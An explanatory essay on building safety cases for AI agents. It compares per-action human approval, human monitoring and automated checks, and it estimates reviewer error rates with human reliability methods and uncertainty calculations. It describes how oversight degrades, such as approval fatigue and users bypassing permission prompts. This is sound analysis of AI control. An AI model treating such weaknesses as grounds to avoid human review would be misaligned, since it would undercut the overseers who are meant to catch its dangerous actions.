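# Human control versus full autonomy: comparing their predictability in AI safety cases

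## What a safety case has to compare

An AI agent is an AI model that can act through tools, for example by running commands, sending messages or changing settings. Suppose a hospital lets an agent change the settings of its live computer network. The hospital can require an engineer to approve each change before it takes effect, or it can rely on automated checks that block changes that look dangerous and allow the rest. Either way, someone will have to show, perhaps to a regulator or the hospital's board, that the arrangement is safe enough. In many industries, the accepted way to do this is with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

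The version with the engineer may well be both safer and easier to predict, but that depends on how often engineers fail at the particular task, which can be measured. Human reliability analysis (HRA), a discipline that developed around nuclear weapons and nuclear power plants, provides methods for identifying how people can fail at a task and estimating how often they will.

The AI company Anthropic has already faced a version of the hospital's choice. Its programming agent, Claude Code, used to ask users by default to approve each action. In August 2026 Anthropic began moving most individual and team accounts to an automated check that blocks destructive or irreversible actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains why. Users were approving 97% of the requests they saw. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced the text of one permission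 request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, such as the hospital's network.

The advice and the experiment are hard to reconcile. But the figures are a vendor's, about its own product, and the testers worked in a test environment with nothing of their own to lose. An engineer responsible for a hospital network might be far more careful, or might not be by the two-hundredth request of the day. A safety case has to estimate numerically how careful that engineer will be and justify the estimate.

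### Claim, argument and evidence

Safety cases formally began in the British nuclear industry in 1965 and later spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include them in their safety policies. The standard definition, in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), requires a case that a system is safe "for a given application in a given environment". So the hospital only has to show that its agent is safe on this network, doing this job, under this form of control.

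In their templates for safety cases about autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) divide a case into three elements. A claim is an assertion about a property of the system. Evidence is the factual material that the case rests on, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. For the hospital, the claim might be that no more than one change in 1,000 will cause an outage. The evidence might include logs of the agent's proposals and a drill in which somebody plants dangerous changes among the ordinary ones and counts how many the engineers stop. The argument would be roughly that, given how often the agent proposes dangerous changes and what share of them the engineers let through, outages will stay below the limit.

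Safety cases tend to omit the argument connecting the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticize one published AI safety case for placing evidence directly beneath the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no reasoning to connect the two. A safety case could easily make the same mistake with the statement "an engineer approves every change", which doesn't establish how many dangerous changes the engineer stops.

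Bloomfield and colleagues also use the term "defeaters" for reasons a claim might fail. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false. The hospital's records would provide one if they showed more outages after reviewed changes than after unreviewed ones. An undercutting defeater is only a reason to doubt the claim, for example that the planted changes in the drill may have been easier to spot than real ones. Claims about human oversight are open to many undercutting defeaters, and a reviewer of a safety case should look for them.

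In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) hold that assurance means a justified claim that failures will not exceed some bound, for instance once in a million demands. On this view, the top claim should state such a bound. They welcome recent work that makes AI more reliable, but point out that showing an improvement does not establish a bound. Likewise, evidence that engineers catch some dangerous changes shows that review helps, but not that outages will stay under one in 1,000. Bloomfield and Rushby also hold that testing alone cannot support a claim about anything beyond everyday risks, and that whoever makes the case must also understand how the system works and how it can fail.

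The bound also has to hold over time. The Ministry of Defence expects a safety case to begin when a system is still a concept, and to include reports on how often safety-relevant events occur once the system is in service. Feakins and colleagues fault AI developers for concentrating on the moment of release. This criticism is especially relevant to human review, because a reviewer's performance can change within hours. In Anthropic's experiment, the testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests.

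### Three arrangements of control

The hospital's two options are in fact the ends of a range, with a third arrangement between them.

With a human in the loop, a person must make or approve each decision before it takes effect. The engineer reads each proposed change and accepts or rejects it. With a human on the loop, the agent makes changes on its own while the engineer watches and can intervene. Under fully autonomous control, no person approves or supervises individual actions, though automated checks may still examine every change, as they do in Claude Code.

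People drift between these arrangements. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which predates the change of default, reports that newer users of Claude Code let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that the share passes 40% among users with 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic reads this as a change in how people supervise, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. This moves them from in the loop to on the loop without anyone having to announce the change. One motive is speed. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, notes that reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or run in parallel.

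A safety case might describe a human in the loop even though users have long since turned off the approval requests. By June 2026, 62% of active Claude Code users had at some point bypassed the permission system or told it not to ask again about shell commands. The case has to describe the arrangement people actually use, and there may be several at once, since even Claude Code's automatic mode returns to manual approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

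The arrangement also determines which human failure the safety case has to quantify. An engineer in the loop fails by approving a dangerous change, while one on the loop fails by noticing it too late or not at all. How much a delay matters depends on whether someone can undo the action. In a sample of nearly a million actions by Anthropic customers' AI agents, Anthropic's own model classified only 0.8% as irreversible. That average offers little reassurance for a hospital, where engineers can restore a setting in a minute but still not undo what happened on a ward in the meantime.

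### Human reliability analysis

*Fifty Years of THERP and Human Reliability Analysis* (Boring, 2012) traces human reliability analysis (HRA) to efforts in the 1950s to make weapons more reliable, and to a 1962 symposium where Alan Swain, a human factors specialist at the American nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, presented the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). *A Method for Performing a Human-Factors Reliability Analysis* (Swain, 1963) sets out its five steps. The analyst defines the system failure, lists the operations that people perform, predicts an error rate for each, works out how those errors affect the system, and recommends changes, after which the calculation starts again. Reliability engineers already did the same for hardware, and Swain remarked that there was nothing basically new in his method.

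Swain then applied the method to nuclear power in a large American study of reactor accidents, published in 1975. After the meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the method became central to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's work on plant safety. The THERP handbook appeared as a draft in 1980 and in final form in 1983. Dozens of other methods have followed, most of them refinements of THERP or reactions against it.

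Swain and Guttmann (1980), in *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, define a human error as an action outside the limits that the system can tolerate. The definition carries no blame. They think most errors in a well-organised plant come from the design of the work, such as bad labels or unusable instructions, and few from the character of the worker. Their basic measure is the human error probability (HEP), the chance that a person or crew fails at a defined task on one occasion. Where good records exist, the estimate is a simple fraction:

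HEP = number of errors of a given type ÷ number of opportunities for that error

In Anthropic's experiment, 910 of the 1,053 testers approved the dangerous command, so the human error probability for that task was about 0.86. Boring gives the usual range for skilled actions as 0.001 to 0.01. It would be rash to apply either figure directly to the hospital. Swain warned in 1963 that error rates in university laboratories are often a hundred times higher than in the field, partly because psychologists design their experiments to produce many errors. Dividing 0.86 by a hundred would give less than 0.01, but nobody knows whether that correction applies to engineers who review AI agents.

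HRA has no table that settles the matter. Most of the probabilities in the handbook are extrapolations from related tasks or the judgment of its two authors, who had not studied work with computer systems and video displays, the kind of work a reviewer of an AI agent does. Swain was frank about this, and later told Boring of the handbook's data tables that "I was not Moses coming down from a mountain". The hospital can still adopt HRA's practice of defining the task, counting the opportunities for error, and stating how uncertain the answer is.

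### Low is not the same as predictable

Swain and Guttmann usually give an HEP as a best estimate followed by a range, for example .01 (.002 to .02). They think there is about a 10% chance that the true value lies outside the range. Part of the spread comes from real differences between people and conditions, and part from the analysts' ignorance.

The best estimate and the range answer different questions. Take two ways of controlling the hospital's agent, with invented figures for the share of changes that end in harm:

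- Arrangement A: best estimate 1%, range 0.9% to 1.1%.
- Arrangement B: best estimate 0.2%, range 0.02% to 2%.

B has the lower failure rate, but A's is more predictable. Over 10,000 changes, the hospital should expect between 90 and 110 harmful ones under A, and between 2 and 200 under B. If the safety case claims that no more than 1.5% of changes will do harm, only the evidence for A supports that claim, even though B is probably better. This is because a claim about an upper bound depends on the top of the range, which for B is 2%. A sensible hospital would try to learn more about B before settling for A. The figures alone do not show which arrangement includes the engineer.

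### Missing a bad change and spoiling a good one

An engineer who reviews changes can do harm by letting a dangerous change through or by turning a good change into a harmful one. HRA has long separated errors of omission, in which a person fails to do something, from errors of commission, in which a person does something wrongly or does something that nobody should have done. Approving a dangerous change could also count as an error of commission, because the engineer has performed the review wrongly. For comparing control arrangements, it is more useful to sort errors by what happens to the change. Missing a bad action is then an omission, and spoiling a good one is a commission. Their frequencies are the miss rate and the wrongful intervention rate, respectively.

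The second error, commission, is easy to overlook. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands recorded whether testers approved them, which counts only omissions. HRA also focused mostly on omissions for years; Boring notes that THERP heavily emphasizes omissions such as a skipped step. If omissions were the only possible error, adding a reviewer could never make things worse, provided that the agent and its automated checks stayed the same. Errors of commission can make things worse, and there are many chances to commit them because most changes are good. Suppose that the agent proposes 10,000 changes, of which 100 are dangerous. An engineer who misses half of the dangerous ones leaves 50. If the same engineer also spoils one good change in 200, say by "correcting" a firewall rule and cutting off the monitors on a ward, that adds about 50 more. The total is then about 100, the same as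 with no engineer.

Errors of commission are also harder to predict. Swain and Guttmann call extra, unrequired actions the weak link of human reliability analysis. They write that nobody can foresee all such actions, and that an analyst can often do no better than give a very broad range. Suppose the hospital knows only that its engineer spoils between one in 2,000 and one in 20 good changes. The expected number of harmful changes is then between about 55 and about 545, compared with about 100 for the agent alone, so in this case the engineer makes the outcome much less predictable.

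The answer is different with other figures. Suppose the agent is new, and the hospital can estimate only that between 10 and 1,000 of its 10,000 changes will be dangerous. If the engineer reliably stops nine in ten of the dangerous changes and spoils none of the safe ones, the range of harmful changes shrinks to between 1 and 100.

Adding a person narrows the range of outcomes in some cases and widens it in others. Even where the law requires human oversight, the safety case must state the resulting range. Whether the range has narrowed depends partly on whether it is measured as a difference or a ratio. With the new agent, the engineer cut the difference between the best and worst cases from 990 harmful changes to 99, but the worst case is still a hundred times the best.

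## Choosing a measure of predictability

Whether an engineer makes the hospital's outages more predictable depends on what the safety case measures. Failure counts vary for at least three reasons, and an arrangement can do well on one and badly on another. The answer can also depend on whether the safety case measures that variation as a difference or a ratio.

### Three reasons for spread

Suppose everyone knows that exactly 1% of the agent's changes end in harm. Over 10,000 changes, the hospital should expect 100 harmful ones, but because of chance variation it will rarely get exactly 100. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the average, is about 10, so 85 or 115 would be unremarkable.

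The failure rate can also vary between people or sessions. One engineer might miss 3% of dangerous changes and a colleague 30%, or the same engineer might do well in the morning and badly in the late afternoon. The rate itself can also be uncertain. A hospital that has just installed an agent doesn't know its failure rate, even if that rate is the same on every shift.

Risk analysts call chance variation "aleatory" and lack of knowledge "epistemic". More data can improve the estimate of an aleatory spread but cannot remove the spread itself, according to the review *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026). Testing the agent another 10,000 times would give a more precise estimate of its failure rate, but the number of failures next year would still vary by chance. Differences between engineers are chance variation for a hospital that has no idea who will be on duty,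 but a hospital that has tested its engineers and sets the rota can take those differences into account.

Which arrangement counts as more predictable can depend on which of these measures is used. Suppose 50 engineers share the work of reviewing changes. Long records show that very close to 1% of reviewed changes end in harm, but the rates under individual engineers range from about 0.3% to 2.4%. The alternative is a new agent with no reviewer. It fails at the same rate on every shift, but the hospital's tests show only that this rate is between 0.3% and 2.4%. Chance variation is about the same in both arrangements. The agent's rate varies less between sessions, but the engineers' overall rate is known more precisely. A manager who wants consistency from day to day would therefore do better with the agent, while one who has to promise a regulator a yearly total would do better with the engineers.

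Published error probabilities often mix these kinds of spread. *A Bayesian model to treat within-category and crew-to-crew variability* (Greco, Podofillini and Dang, 2021) lists five sources of spread around a human error probability: differences between crews, differences between situations that an analyst would describe in the same words, disagreement among analysts about how to rate a situation, limits of their methods, and scarce data. In THERP, a single error factor has to cover all of this. The error factor is the 95th percentile of an uncertain rate divided by its median, so a factor of 5 means the rate could plausibly be five times the median. THERP's developers set these factors by judgment.

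Greco and colleagues also warn that pooling data from different crews can make an estimate look too certain. Suppose ten engineers each face 100 planted dangerous changes and together miss 100 of the 1,000. Treating the data as one sample gives a miss rate of 10% with a standard error of about 1 percentage point. But if the engineers' true miss rates differ with a standard deviation of 13 points, the standard error of the average is about 4 points. When predicting a newly hired engineer's miss rate, the hospital should allow for the full standard deviation of 13 points.

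"Predictability" has another meaning in some AI research. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, use it to mean whether an AI system's stated confidence matches how often it is right, and whether that confidence separates its successes from its failures. This helps in deciding which actions to send to a reviewer, but it isn't enough to estimate how many harmful actions to expect next year.

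### When a reviewer lowers the average

Before asking how far the failure rate could stray, the safety case needs the rate itself. Let P be the chance that the agent's action is dangerous, after any automated checks that both arrangements share. Let Q be the reviewer's miss rate and W the wrongful intervention rate. A reviewed action ends in harm if it is dangerous and gets past the reviewer, which has probability P × Q, or if it is correct until the reviewer spoils it, which has probability (1 − P) × W. The residual failure rate is the sum:

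R = PQ + (1 − P)W

The formula assumes that every missed dangerous action does harm and that stopping one always prevents it. Without the reviewer, the failure rate is simply P. The reviewer therefore lowers the average failure rate only if PQ + (1 − P)W is less than P, which rearranges to:

W < P(1 − Q) / (1 − P)

The numerator is the harm the reviewer prevents, and the denominator is the share of actions the reviewer could spoil. In the earlier example of an engineer who misses half of 100 dangerous changes and spoils one good change in 200, W is 0.005 and the threshold is about 0.00505. The engineer made almost no difference because the two values are nearly equal.

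The condition is very hard to meet when the agent rarely causes harm. Suppose P = 0.0001, Q = 0.1 and W = 0.001. In a million changes, the agent alone would cause 100 harmful outcomes. The reviewer stops 90 of them but spoils about 1,000 of the 999,900 good changes. With the 10 that the reviewer misses, the total is about 1,010, so human control makes failure about ten times as frequent. To break even, the reviewer would have to spoil no more than one good change in 11,000. Even a reviewer who caught every dangerous change would have to keep W below about one in 10,000.

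If the agent fails a hundred times as often (P = 0.01), the threshold for W rises to about 0.009, and a reviewer with W = 0.001 now reduces the failure rate from 1% to about 0.2%. So a safety case written for one version of an agent can become wrong when the developer releases a better one, even if the reviewer performs as before. Measurements are needed to show whether real reviewers come anywhere near these values of Q and W.

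The formula also counts every harm equally, which is often unreasonable. Pan and colleagues note that most failures of AI agents are benign while a few are catastrophic, and they recommend multiplying the frequency of violations by their average severity. In the example with P = 0.0001, the reviewer prevents 90 harmful outcomes and causes about 1,000. The reviewer would still reduce the total damage if a missed dangerous change did more than about 11 times the damage of a spoiled good one. This may well be true of a hospital network, where a dangerous change could take down every ward and a mistaken correction might disconnect one printer. But the safety case would have to include that argument explicitly and show where the severity estimates come from.

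### Difference and ratio

In practice, P, Q and W are all uncertain. If they are independent, we can find the average of R by putting their averages into the formula. The spread is harder to calculate, and is easiest to see when W is zero and R = PQ.

The coefficient of variation (CV) is the standard deviation divided by the mean, which makes it a measure of relative spread. For independent P and Q:

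1 + CV(R)² = (1 + CV(P)²)(1 + CV(Q)²)

Unless the hospital knows Q exactly, the last bracket is greater than 1, so R has a greater relative spread than P. Adding an imperfectly understood reviewer to an imperfectly understood agent therefore always increases the hospital's uncertainty about the failure rate, measured as a proportion of that rate.

Absolute spread usually moves the other way, because the reviewer shrinks the whole range. Suppose that P has a mean of 0.01 and an error factor of 3, that Q has a mean of 0.1 and an error factor of 5, and that both follow lognormal distributions. A lognormal quantity is one whose logarithm follows the familiar bell curve, and THERP assumes this shape for human error probabilities. The standard deviation of the logarithm is ln(EF) / 1.645, where EF is the error factor, and the other figures follow from it:

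| | Agent alone | Agent with reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean failure rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Standard deviation | 0.75 percentage points | 0.175 percentage points |
| Coefficient of variation | 0.75 | 1.75 |
| Error factor | 3 | about 7 |
| 5th to 95th percentile | 0.27% to 2.4% | 0.007% to 0.35% |

The reviewer cuts the standard deviation from about 0.0075 to 0.00175 and raises the coefficient of variation from 0.75 to 1.75. Someone can therefore cite the standard deviation to argue that human control makes the system more predictable, or the coefficient of variation to argue the opposite.

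The combined error factor comes from a simple rule. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the variances of independent quantities add, so:

EF(R) = exp √(ln² EF(P) + ln² EF(Q))

With factors of 3 and 5 this gives about 7. Multiplying them to get 15 would be too pessimistic, because it assumes that both rates turn out badly at once. The rule works only for products of independent lognormal quantities, so it fails once W is above zero and R becomes a sum. The usual solution is then a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws values for P, Q and W from their distributions, calculates R, and repeats this thousands of times. The lognormal is also a poor choice when Q is close to 1, because it allows probabilities above 1. SPAR-H, another method of human reliability analysis, avoids this problem by using a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1.

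Adding the reviewer can also increase absolute spread if the hospital already knows P very precisely. For the reviewer described in the table, this happens when the standard deviation of P is less than about 13% of its mean. If P is known to be exactly 0.01, adding the reviewer raises the standard deviation from zero to about 0.0013. Nobody should object to this increase, because with W at zero the reviewer can only remove failures, so any upper bound that holds for the agent alone still holds.

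For a safety case that claims an upper bound, the 95th percentile is therefore more useful than either measure of spread. In the example, adding the reviewer lowers it from 2.4% to 0.35%. Relative spread still matters to whoever relies on the estimate. A board that expects 10 harmful changes in 10,000 with the reviewer should be prepared for a true rate 3.5 times as high, compared with 2.4 times the expected rate for the agent alone.

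Nuclear regulators in the United States often compare the mean with the limit instead. Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues (2017), in *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*, defend this as simple and consistent with how the Nuclear Regulatory Commission defined its safety goals. They add that the mean reflects the uncertainty to some extent, because a long upper tail raises it. In typical reactor studies, the mean falls between the 70th and 80th percentiles. For the reviewed arrangement in the table, it is at about the 72nd percentile. If the hospital's limit is one harmful change in 1,000, the mean for this arrangement just meets it, even though there is a 28% chance that the true rate is higher. The arrangement fails if the limit applies to the 95th percentile. The safety case has to state which comparison it uses, preferably before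 anyone has seen the results.

A bad system can also have a narrow spread. Suppose that the earlier agent's P still averages 0.0001, but with an error factor of 10 because dangerous changes are too rare to count well, and that the hospital knows its reviewer extremely well, with Q fixed at 0.1 and W averaging 0.001 with an error factor of only 1.2. Adding the reviewer more than halves the standard deviation and reduces the coefficient of variation from about 2.5 to 0.11. The system is now more predictable by both measures, but it fails ten times as often.

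### From a rate to a count

A hospital experiences failures as a number of incidents, so the safety case should also give the spread of the count. Let K be the number of failures in N actions that all share one uncertain rate R, and let r be the mean of R. If the rate were known, the variance of the count (the square of its standard deviation) would be NR(1 − R). Averaged over the possible rates, this is N[r(1 − r) − Var(R)]. But the expected count NR is itself uncertain, which adds N²Var(R). Together:

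Var(K) = Nr(1 − r) + N(N − 1)Var(R)

The first term is close to pure chance variation and grows in proportion to the number of actions. The second arises because all the actions share the same uncertain rate, and it grows roughly with the square of that number. The second term is zero for a single action, so two arrangements with the same average rate are equally predictable over one action, however little anyone knows about them. Their predictability can differ only over multiple actions.

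In the table's agent-alone case, chance variation is the larger term up to about 177 changes. Over 10,000 changes, the chance term is 99 and the term for the uncertain rate is about 5,620. The count has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of about 76, whereas the standard deviation would be 10 if the hospital knew the rate exactly. With the reviewer, the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is about 18. A safety case that includes only the chance term would greatly understate the risk of a bad year.

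### Many reviewers, one model

The second term is so large because every action shares the same unknown rate. Human reviewers don't share one in the same way. Suppose 50 people do the whole job without an AI, each handling 200 of the 10,000 changes, and their failure rates vary around a known average of 1% with the same standard deviation as before, 0.75 percentage points. If the rates are independent, high and low rates largely cancel out, and the standard deviation of the yearly count is about 14.5 instead of 76.

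Errors don't cancel out this way across 50 copies of one AI model, because the copies don't differ in judgment. If the model gets a kind of firewall rule wrong, it does so on every shift and in every hospital that uses the model.

Drouin and colleagues use two valves of the same type to show how much a shared unknown failure rate matters. The valves' rates come from the same data, and the system fails if both valves fail. An analyst who treats the rates as separate unknowns gets a mean system failure probability of 2.3 in a million. Treating them correctly, as one unknown rate, gives 6 in a million and a variance about 50 times as large, because if the rate is high for one valve, it is also high for the other. Drouin and colleagues distinguish this from common-cause failure, in which one event disables several components. Copies of a model can have both problems, and Pan and colleagues cite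 recent experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together.

But differences between people only partly average out, because engineers share training, screens and workloads, and they all review the same AI. In the table's reviewed arrangement, the standard deviation of the count is about 18 if the error factor of 5 describes uncertainty about one miss rate that all the engineers share. It is about 8.4 if the factor describes differences between 50 independent engineers whose average miss rate is known. Hiring thousands more would only reduce it to about 8.1, because the uncertainty about the agent remains. At a small hospital with one engineer on the night shift, these differences hardly average out at all.

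Uniformity also helps, because testing any copy of a model provides evidence about all of them. After 10,000 representative tests, the hospital could estimate a failure rate of around 1% with a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. The standard deviation for the next 10,000 changes would then be about 14, roughly the same as for the 50 people working alone. This makes the autonomous arrangement look much better, if the tests resemble real work and the failure rate stays constant.

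The rate may not stay constant. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions between December 2017 and November 2019 when self-driving cars on public roads in California left autonomous mode. They fitted a steady trend for each company, adjusted for miles driven, and compared the remaining scatter with what chance alone would produce. The variance was close to the chance level for Cruise and Zoox, but twice that level for Waymo and three times for Pony AI. After allowing for the extra scatter, Waymo's apparent improvement was indistinguishable from no change. The cars are old, and leaving autonomous mode is not the same as crashing. But it would be a mistake to assume there is no variation between sessions merely because no human is making the decisions.

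### Do more human decisions mean less predictability?

*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general argument that human involvement makes a system less predictable. It models a person working with a machine as an "oracle machine", which in the theory of computation is a program that can pause, ask an outside source a question, and continue with whatever answer it receives. Here the outside source is the person.

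Their classification depends on the number of "real queries", which are questions whose answers can change what the machine might output. The option of an emergency stop doesn't count as one.

- In trivial monitoring there are no real queries. The person can let the machine finish or stop it. A route planner that offers a driver a single route to accept or reject works this way. In formal terms, the machine computes a total function, which has a fixed output for every input.
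- In endpoint action there is exactly one real query, at the end, and the answer becomes the output. The driver chooses from several routes. This corresponds to a many-one reduction, in which a program prepares one question and returns the answer.
- In involved interaction there is more than one real query, and possibly no limit on the number. The planner asks when the driver is leaving and who else is coming, and uses each answer to decide what to ask next. This corresponds to a Turing reduction, in which a program can keep asking and computing.

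By this classification, an engineer who can only approve or reject changes is a trivial monitor, even though they are in the loop in the ordinary sense. The category also depends on what people do in practice. Chiodo and colleagues discuss a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which the EU's Court of Justice held that lenders relied so heavily on the agency's scores that the scores amounted to automated decisions. The lenders appeared to be taking an endpoint action, but they were passing on the machine's output.

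The first version of the paper, from May 2025, describes setups with more human queries as "necessarily less predictable". Each query is a point where the computation can branch, so more queries mean more possible paths. Despite the loss of predictability, this version favours involved interaction because it gives people more chances to spot problems and apply their own values.

The argument has some merit if the goal is to prove that no possible path leads to harm. An analyst then has to check every branch and, without knowing anything about the person, allow for every answer they might give. But a safety case usually makes a claim about how often harm occurs, which depends much more on how probable each branch is than on how many branches there are.

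Suppose a machine asks an engineer 20 yes-or-no questions, so its computation can follow just over a million possible paths. If the engineer gives the expected answer to each question 99.9% of the time, independently, the computation has a 98% chance of following one particular path. Another machine asks a single question, to which either answer is equally likely. It has only two paths but is far less predictable, because nobody can guess which one it will take with better than 50% accuracy.

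Many paths can also lead to equally safe outcomes. If the agent isn't sure which of two servers an instruction refers to, asking the engineer adds a path but makes the right result more likely. Removing the engineer doesn't make harm predictable. A deterministic agent always gives the same output for the same input, but the hospital still doesn't know which of next year's inputs will produce a dangerous change. An engineer who approves everything adds no uncertainty, but doesn't prevent any dangerous changes either.

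Chiodo and colleagues dropped the claim about predictability in their September 2025 revision of *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. The first version treated less predictability as less explainability, but in the revision they argue that more queries make a system easier to explain, because each one shows something of what the machine is doing. An appendix compares the human to a random oracle, whose answers follow a probability distribution, and notes that such a machine works well if most of the possible oracles lead to the correct output. The branch count did not include these probabilities. The authors also imagine a person who flips a coin each morning to choose that day's moral compass, which would be an extreme case of variation between sessions.

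More questions can still make a system worse, since each is another opportunity for human error. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of causing harm, the chance that at least one of 20 answers causes harm is 18%. If the chance per answer is 0.01%, the combined chance is only 0.2%, and the questions may well prevent more harm than that.

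## Estimating how often the human will fail

The hospital's safety case needs estimates of the engineer's miss rate (Q) and wrongful intervention rate (W). Human reliability analysis can supply first estimates before anyone has watched an engineer at work. But when analysts tested their methods on nuclear power plant simulators, their estimates for the same task often differed by more than a factor of ten, so the safety case must also state how wrong its estimates could be.

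### The steps of an analysis

The methods differ in detail, but an analyst usually works in this order:

1. Define the failure event. The hospital's engineer fails by approving a change that would cause an outage. The task starts when the request appears and ends when the engineer responds.
2. Break down the task into the parts that must succeed.
3. Identify how each part can fail. The engineer might overlook a dangerous line, or see it and misjudge its effect.
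4. Choose a base error rate for each kind of failure.
5. Adjust the base rates for conditions such as interruptions or poor instructions.
6. Add the chance that the person does everything right but runs out of time.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets out its own method, which follows these steps, in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022). The report warns that events that look alike can have different error probabilities because their definitions differ. For example, approving a dangerous change is more common than approving one and then failing to reverse it within ten minutes. For the second step, it advises analysts to treat the whole event as a single task at first and split it only where conditions differ between the parts, because too many small parts would hide the context.

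### Four methods

THERP, the oldest of the methods compared here, estimates error probabilities for small actions. The analyst looks up each action's error probability in the handbook and multiplies it by factors for stress and experience. The handbook gives 0.003 for omitting an item from a long checklist that the worker ticks off, and moderately high stress doubles this to 0.006 for a skilled worker. THERP also has formulas for dependence, which raise the probability of a second error after a first.

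HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, dates from Britain in the 1980s and works with whole tasks. The analyst picks one of a few generic task types, each with a base rate, and then picks from a list of error-producing conditions. Each condition has a maximum multiplier M, and the analyst judges what proportion A of the full effect applies:

HEP = base rate × [(M₁ − 1)A₁ + 1] × [(M₂ − 1)A₂ + 1] × …

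A routine, highly practised and quick task has a base human error probability (HEP) of 0.02. A shortage of time can multiply this by up to 11. If the analyst judges that three-tenths of the full effect applies, the multiplier is 4 and the HEP rises to 0.08.

SPAR-H starts from only two base rates, 0.01 for diagnosis and 0.001 for action. The analyst multiplies the base rate by eight factors, including stress, complexity and available time. If three or more of them are adverse, a correction keeps the result below 1:

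HEP = N × M / [N × (M − 1) + 1]

Here N is the base rate and M is the product of the multipliers. For a diagnosis under high stress (a multiplier of 2), with high complexity (5) and low experience (10), M is 100. Simply multiplying N by M would give a failure probability of 1, but the corrected HEP is about 0.5.

IDHEAS-ECA adds the effects of adverse conditions instead of multiplying them. Suppose two conditions each make errors ten times as likely. SPAR-H would multiply the base error rate by 100, as would HEART if both conditions were at full effect. IDHEAS-ECA would multiply it by 19, because each condition adds 9 to a starting value of 1. So two analysts could agree about the task and every condition, but get error rates that differ by a factor of about five because they used different methods.

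### IDHEAS-ECA in full

IDHEAS-ECA divides the mental work of a task into five functions, each of which can fail:

- **Detection** is noticing cues or gathering information. The engineer sees the line that would disconnect a ward's monitors.
- **Understanding** is making sense of that information. The engineer works out what the line would do.
- **Decisionmaking** is choosing a response. The engineer decides to reject the change.
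- **Action execution** is carrying out the decision. The engineer clicks the right button.
- **Interteam coordination** is cooperation between separate teams. It applies only if, say, the engineer has to consult the ward before deciding.

The analyst then considers 20 performance-influencing factors, which cover the environment, the system, the personnel and the task. Three of them set the base error rate for each function: how familiar the situation is, how complete and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. Their error probabilities combine as follows:

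P(base) = 1 − (1 − P(familiarity)) × (1 − P(information)) × (1 − P(complexity))

If none of the three causes any difficulty, the analyst uses a minimum error probability of 0.0001 for detection and action execution, and 0.001 for the other functions. The NRC assumes that these values are the best a crew can achieve with supervision and colleagues who check each other's work.

The other 17 factors have weights. A weight is the error rate under an adverse condition divided by the error rate without it, so a weight of 2 means twice as many errors. For each function:

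P(function) = P(base) × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …] / Re

Re is a recovery factor for errors that people notice and correct in time. It normally stays at 1, because many of the base rates and weights already come from people who checked their own work or had a colleague check it. A high base rate combined with several large weights can push the result above 1, in which case the analyst has to cap it at 1.

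A task fails if any of its functions fails. The probability of such a failure, Pc, is 1 minus the product of the chances that each function succeeds. The last step adds Pt, the probability that the person needs more time than the situation allows:

HEP = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

Pt can be very sensitive to assumptions. In an example from NRC, a crew typically needs 20 minutes and has 30. Pt is 0.29% if both times follow lognormal distributions, 2.5% if the time available follows a Weibull distribution instead, and 0.013% if the crew always has exactly 30 minutes. The highest figure is nearly 200 times the lowest, even though the typical times are practically the same.

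For an engineer in the loop, Pt is close to zero as long as the agent waits for an answer. It matters much more for an engineer on the loop. Suppose the engineer typically needs 6 minutes to notice a bad change, understand it and reverse it, and the ward's monitors fail after 10 minutes. NRC gives a typical spread for completion times in control rooms, equivalent to an error factor of about 1.6. With that spread, the engineer would be too late in about 3% of cases. If the monitors failed after 8 minutes, the engineer would be too late in about 15%.

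### Where the error rates come from

Swain and Guttmann had to rely largely on judgment for their error rates. The NRC has since collected data from nuclear plants, other industries and laboratory experiments. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra sort data gathered up to June 2020 into 27 tables in their draft report, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*. They use several studies to show how they process data, and advise against using the figures from these examples directly in an analysis, but the patterns are informative.

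One study covered thousands of radio transmissions in which pilots read back messages from air traffic controllers. Pilots misstated or left out something in 3.6% of readbacks when the message contained 5 items. The error rate was 11% at 11 items, 23% at 15, and more than 50% above 20. These percentages probably don't apply to the hospital, because an engineer can look at a request again, while a pilot has to remember the message. Still, an engineer who can reliably check a change with five settings may not be able to do the same with twenty.

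In a laboratory experiment, researchers interrupted people who were carrying out a memorised sequence of steps on a computer. Participants lost their place 2% of the time without an interruption, 4% after a 3-second interruption, 10% after 13 seconds and 14% after 22 seconds. Other kinds of error stayed at 2%. For an engineer who takes a phone call halfway through a long change, the main danger may be resuming at the wrong step.

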